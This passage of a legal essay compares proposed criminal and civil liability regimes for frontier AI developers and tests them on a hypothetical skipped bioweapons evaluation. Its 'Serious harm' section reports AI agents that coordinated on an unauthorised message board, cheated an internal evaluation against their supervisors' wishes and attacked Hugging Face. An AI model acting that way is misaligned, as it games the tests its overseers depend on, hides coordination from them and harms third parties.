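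The objection that the offence is vague is stronger when a company took serious precautions than when it took none. Rinaldini shares Meta's concern, especially about gross negligence, and hopes judges will not turn the offence into liability without fault. But judges have some experience with such questions. Il Sole 24 Ore compares the offence to an older Italian crime of omitting precautions against workplace accidents, and suggests that courts could consider how novel the system was and how thoroughly the developer had tested it.

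Meta also argued that a developer cannot foresee every malicious use of a general-purpose system. That is true, but bioweapons evaluations exist because people have foreseen one such use. Meta was also lobbying against a law that might apply to its own staff, but its proposed amendment was sensible. It would have made an omission criminal only if it breached a duty that the AI Act specifically places on the defendant. The offence would then have required both a clear breach and a danger.

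### Serious harm

Under Slabe's proposal, criminal liability would begin only once a danger had turned into harm. Slabe made the proposal in response to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by AI agents using OpenAI's models. Slabe cites an investigation that found around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and around 700 had joined the attack. Axios reported that the agents were trying to cheat on an internal evaluation and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' wishes.

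A person who did this would have committed several crimes. But an AI system is not a legal person, and a company is normally guilty only if a person acting for it is guilty. Slabe concludes that the conduct was "unreachable in law". Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. This made commercial sense for a smaller company, but it meant that no court examined whether OpenAI's precautions had been reasonable.

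One solution would be to treat an AI system like an employee, making the company responsible for its conduct. Diamantis, who has criticised how courts attribute knowledge to companies, has developed such a proposal. Slabe objects that it would make the company guilty however good its safeguards were. Courts would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns in the system's behaviour that could be difficult and expensive to prove.

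Slabe would instead make it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious harm. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold. Deployment would include internal use, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not a public product. The company would be convicted unless it proved that it "took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence".

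Slabe's proposal is modelled on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud, created in 2023. If someone associated with a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe also places the burden of proof on the company, because the company holds the evidence. This makes sense for AI, since outsiders could hardly reconstruct what a developer tested and why. But this burden also means that a jury could convict a company even if the jurors were unsure whether it had been careless.

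Under this offence, the example company would commit no crime by releasing its model. If someone later used the model to start an epidemic, the company would struggle to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions, because it had knowingly skipped a test the law required. That might make executives more careful, but like any penalty that applies only after a disaster, it may not deter a company that could never pay for the damage.

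The offence might not cover the incident that prompted it. Slabe writes that the damage was contained, and leaves lawmakers to choose the threshold. A threshold high enough to spare companies from prosecution over trivial faults could easily exclude an attack by several hundred agents that hurt nobody. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave.

### No crime at all

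Anthropic's June 2026 framework relies on civil penalties, even for openly skipping a required evaluation. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue. The framework would also prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about evaluations and compliance. It proposes no criminal penalty for either violation.

Anthropic would require tests for four risks, including biological weapons, so the example company could not avoid the evaluation by leaving it out of its own policy. Anthropic gives no percentage for the penalty, and the proposal's strength depends heavily on that number.

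Anthropic also sets out options for blocking dangerous models. In one, an agency could act if a developer had not completed a required evaluation, if the evaluator lacked independence or sufficient access, or if the tests found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, a legislature could require the agency to seek these measures in court and only for the listed violations.

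Anthropic is one of the companies these rules would govern, and its executives could be prosecuted under any criminal offence they created. That gives the company a reason to leave prison out of its proposal, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Fines tied to revenue could hurt Anthropic much more than the penalties it faces in California today.

### The example company under all six

Suppose the example company has openly released its model without the bioweapons evaluation, and each bill or law applies to the company as far as its wording allows. Now suppose also that, a month after the release, government scientists test the model and conclude that it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Officials order the company to suspend the model. The chief executive distrusts the result, announces that he will not comply, and keeps the model running, but nobody has been hurt so far.

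| Text | What a crime requires besides the breach | Is openly skipping the test a crime? | Is defying the order a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's lapsed bill | Nothing | Yes, with a fine but no prison | The skipped test still is; prison only if serious harm follows |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Work on a banned or paused system | During the pause, the training is; afterwards unclear | Only if the model is banned or paused |
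| FRONTIER Act | Willful violation of an emergency order | No | Yes, with up to 10 years in prison |
| Italy's article 437-bis | A real danger from a high-risk system | Probably not | Only if the model is part of a high-risk system |
| Slabe's proposal | Serious harm | No | No, unless harm follows |
| Anthropic's framework | No crime proposed | No | No new crime, but contempt of court if a judge made the order |

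None of the five texts that create crimes makes deception a general requirement. But the example company would have been convicted for the missing test itself only under Canada's bill, and even then the chief executive would not have gone to prison for it.

### What an order can and cannot do

The FRONTIER Act avoids much of the difficulty of making knowing breach a crime. As under Britain's Online Safety Act, an order addressed to the company leaves little doubt about what the law requires or whether executives knew. Courts' differing interpretations of "willfully" would also matter less.

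Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would also normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to explain itself and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. An executive who ignores that warning and then the order has made a much more deliberate choice than one who misjudged a test before a launch.

A serious gap in this design is that the threat of ten years in prison falls more on a developer that tests for danger than on one that chooses not to. An emergency order depends on a finding of danger, and the government may have little or no evidence of danger if nobody ran the evaluation. A developer that runs it and gets an alarming result has to include that result in its public report, which gives the Secretary grounds for an order.

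Some parts of the FRONTIER Act reduce this problem. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the Secretary would not have to show that an attack was days away. Results from a competitor's similar model might be enough. The verification organisations would have access to the biggest developers' records and systems, report at least every six months, and have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk. The Department of Commerce could also demand an extra assessment, for example after a major change to a model.

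But all of this takes time, and a company that refused the extra assessment would face only civil penalties and a possible court order. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so no official could do so if the Secretary lacked the evidence for an order.

A legislature could close the gap by letting officials issue a suspension order because a company has not run the evaluation. Officials would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, and the company could end the suspension by running the evaluation. Anthropic already treats an incomplete evaluation as a reason to forbid further releases. If the FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty applied to these orders, executives could go to prison for refusing to find out whether their product was dangerous, but only after an official had told them to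 find out.

Opponents of criminal penalties will worry that the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, could suspend the model of a developer that had criticised the administration. Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary's own department conducts, and the order lapses by 15 April unless a final order replaces it. Until then, no court may suspend the order, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. An executive could therefore commit a crime by disobeying an order that no judge had examined.

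The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but it apparently cannot argue in a later prosecution that the order was invalid. The Supreme Court accepted a similar rule in *Yakus v. United States*, a 1944 case about wartime limits on the price of beef, because the defendants could have challenged the limits separately. The rule stops a company from ignoring an order in the hope that a jury will reject the order years later. It also means that an executive could go to prison for defying an order about a model that was never dangerous, so this crime does not always involve the independent wrong that opponents demand.

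The bill has some protections against abuse. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days, produce adequate evidence at the hearing, and publish any final order. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same matter without materially different facts. I think Congress should also let a judge review a provisional order within a few days. That review would make the threat of prison easier to defend, and the government would lose little by it if its evidence was good.

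The 45 days give the example company enough time to complete its six-week evaluation. If the company still controls the model, an order issued soon after the release could therefore work well, and nobody would need to go to prison unless the company refused to comply.

An order comes too late once the company has published the model's weights, and the FRONTIER Act lets a developer wait until the day of release to publish its report. The chief executive could therefore obey every order he received and still have exposed the public to any danger the skipped test would have found. The law could threaten prison in such a case only by making the release itself a crime.
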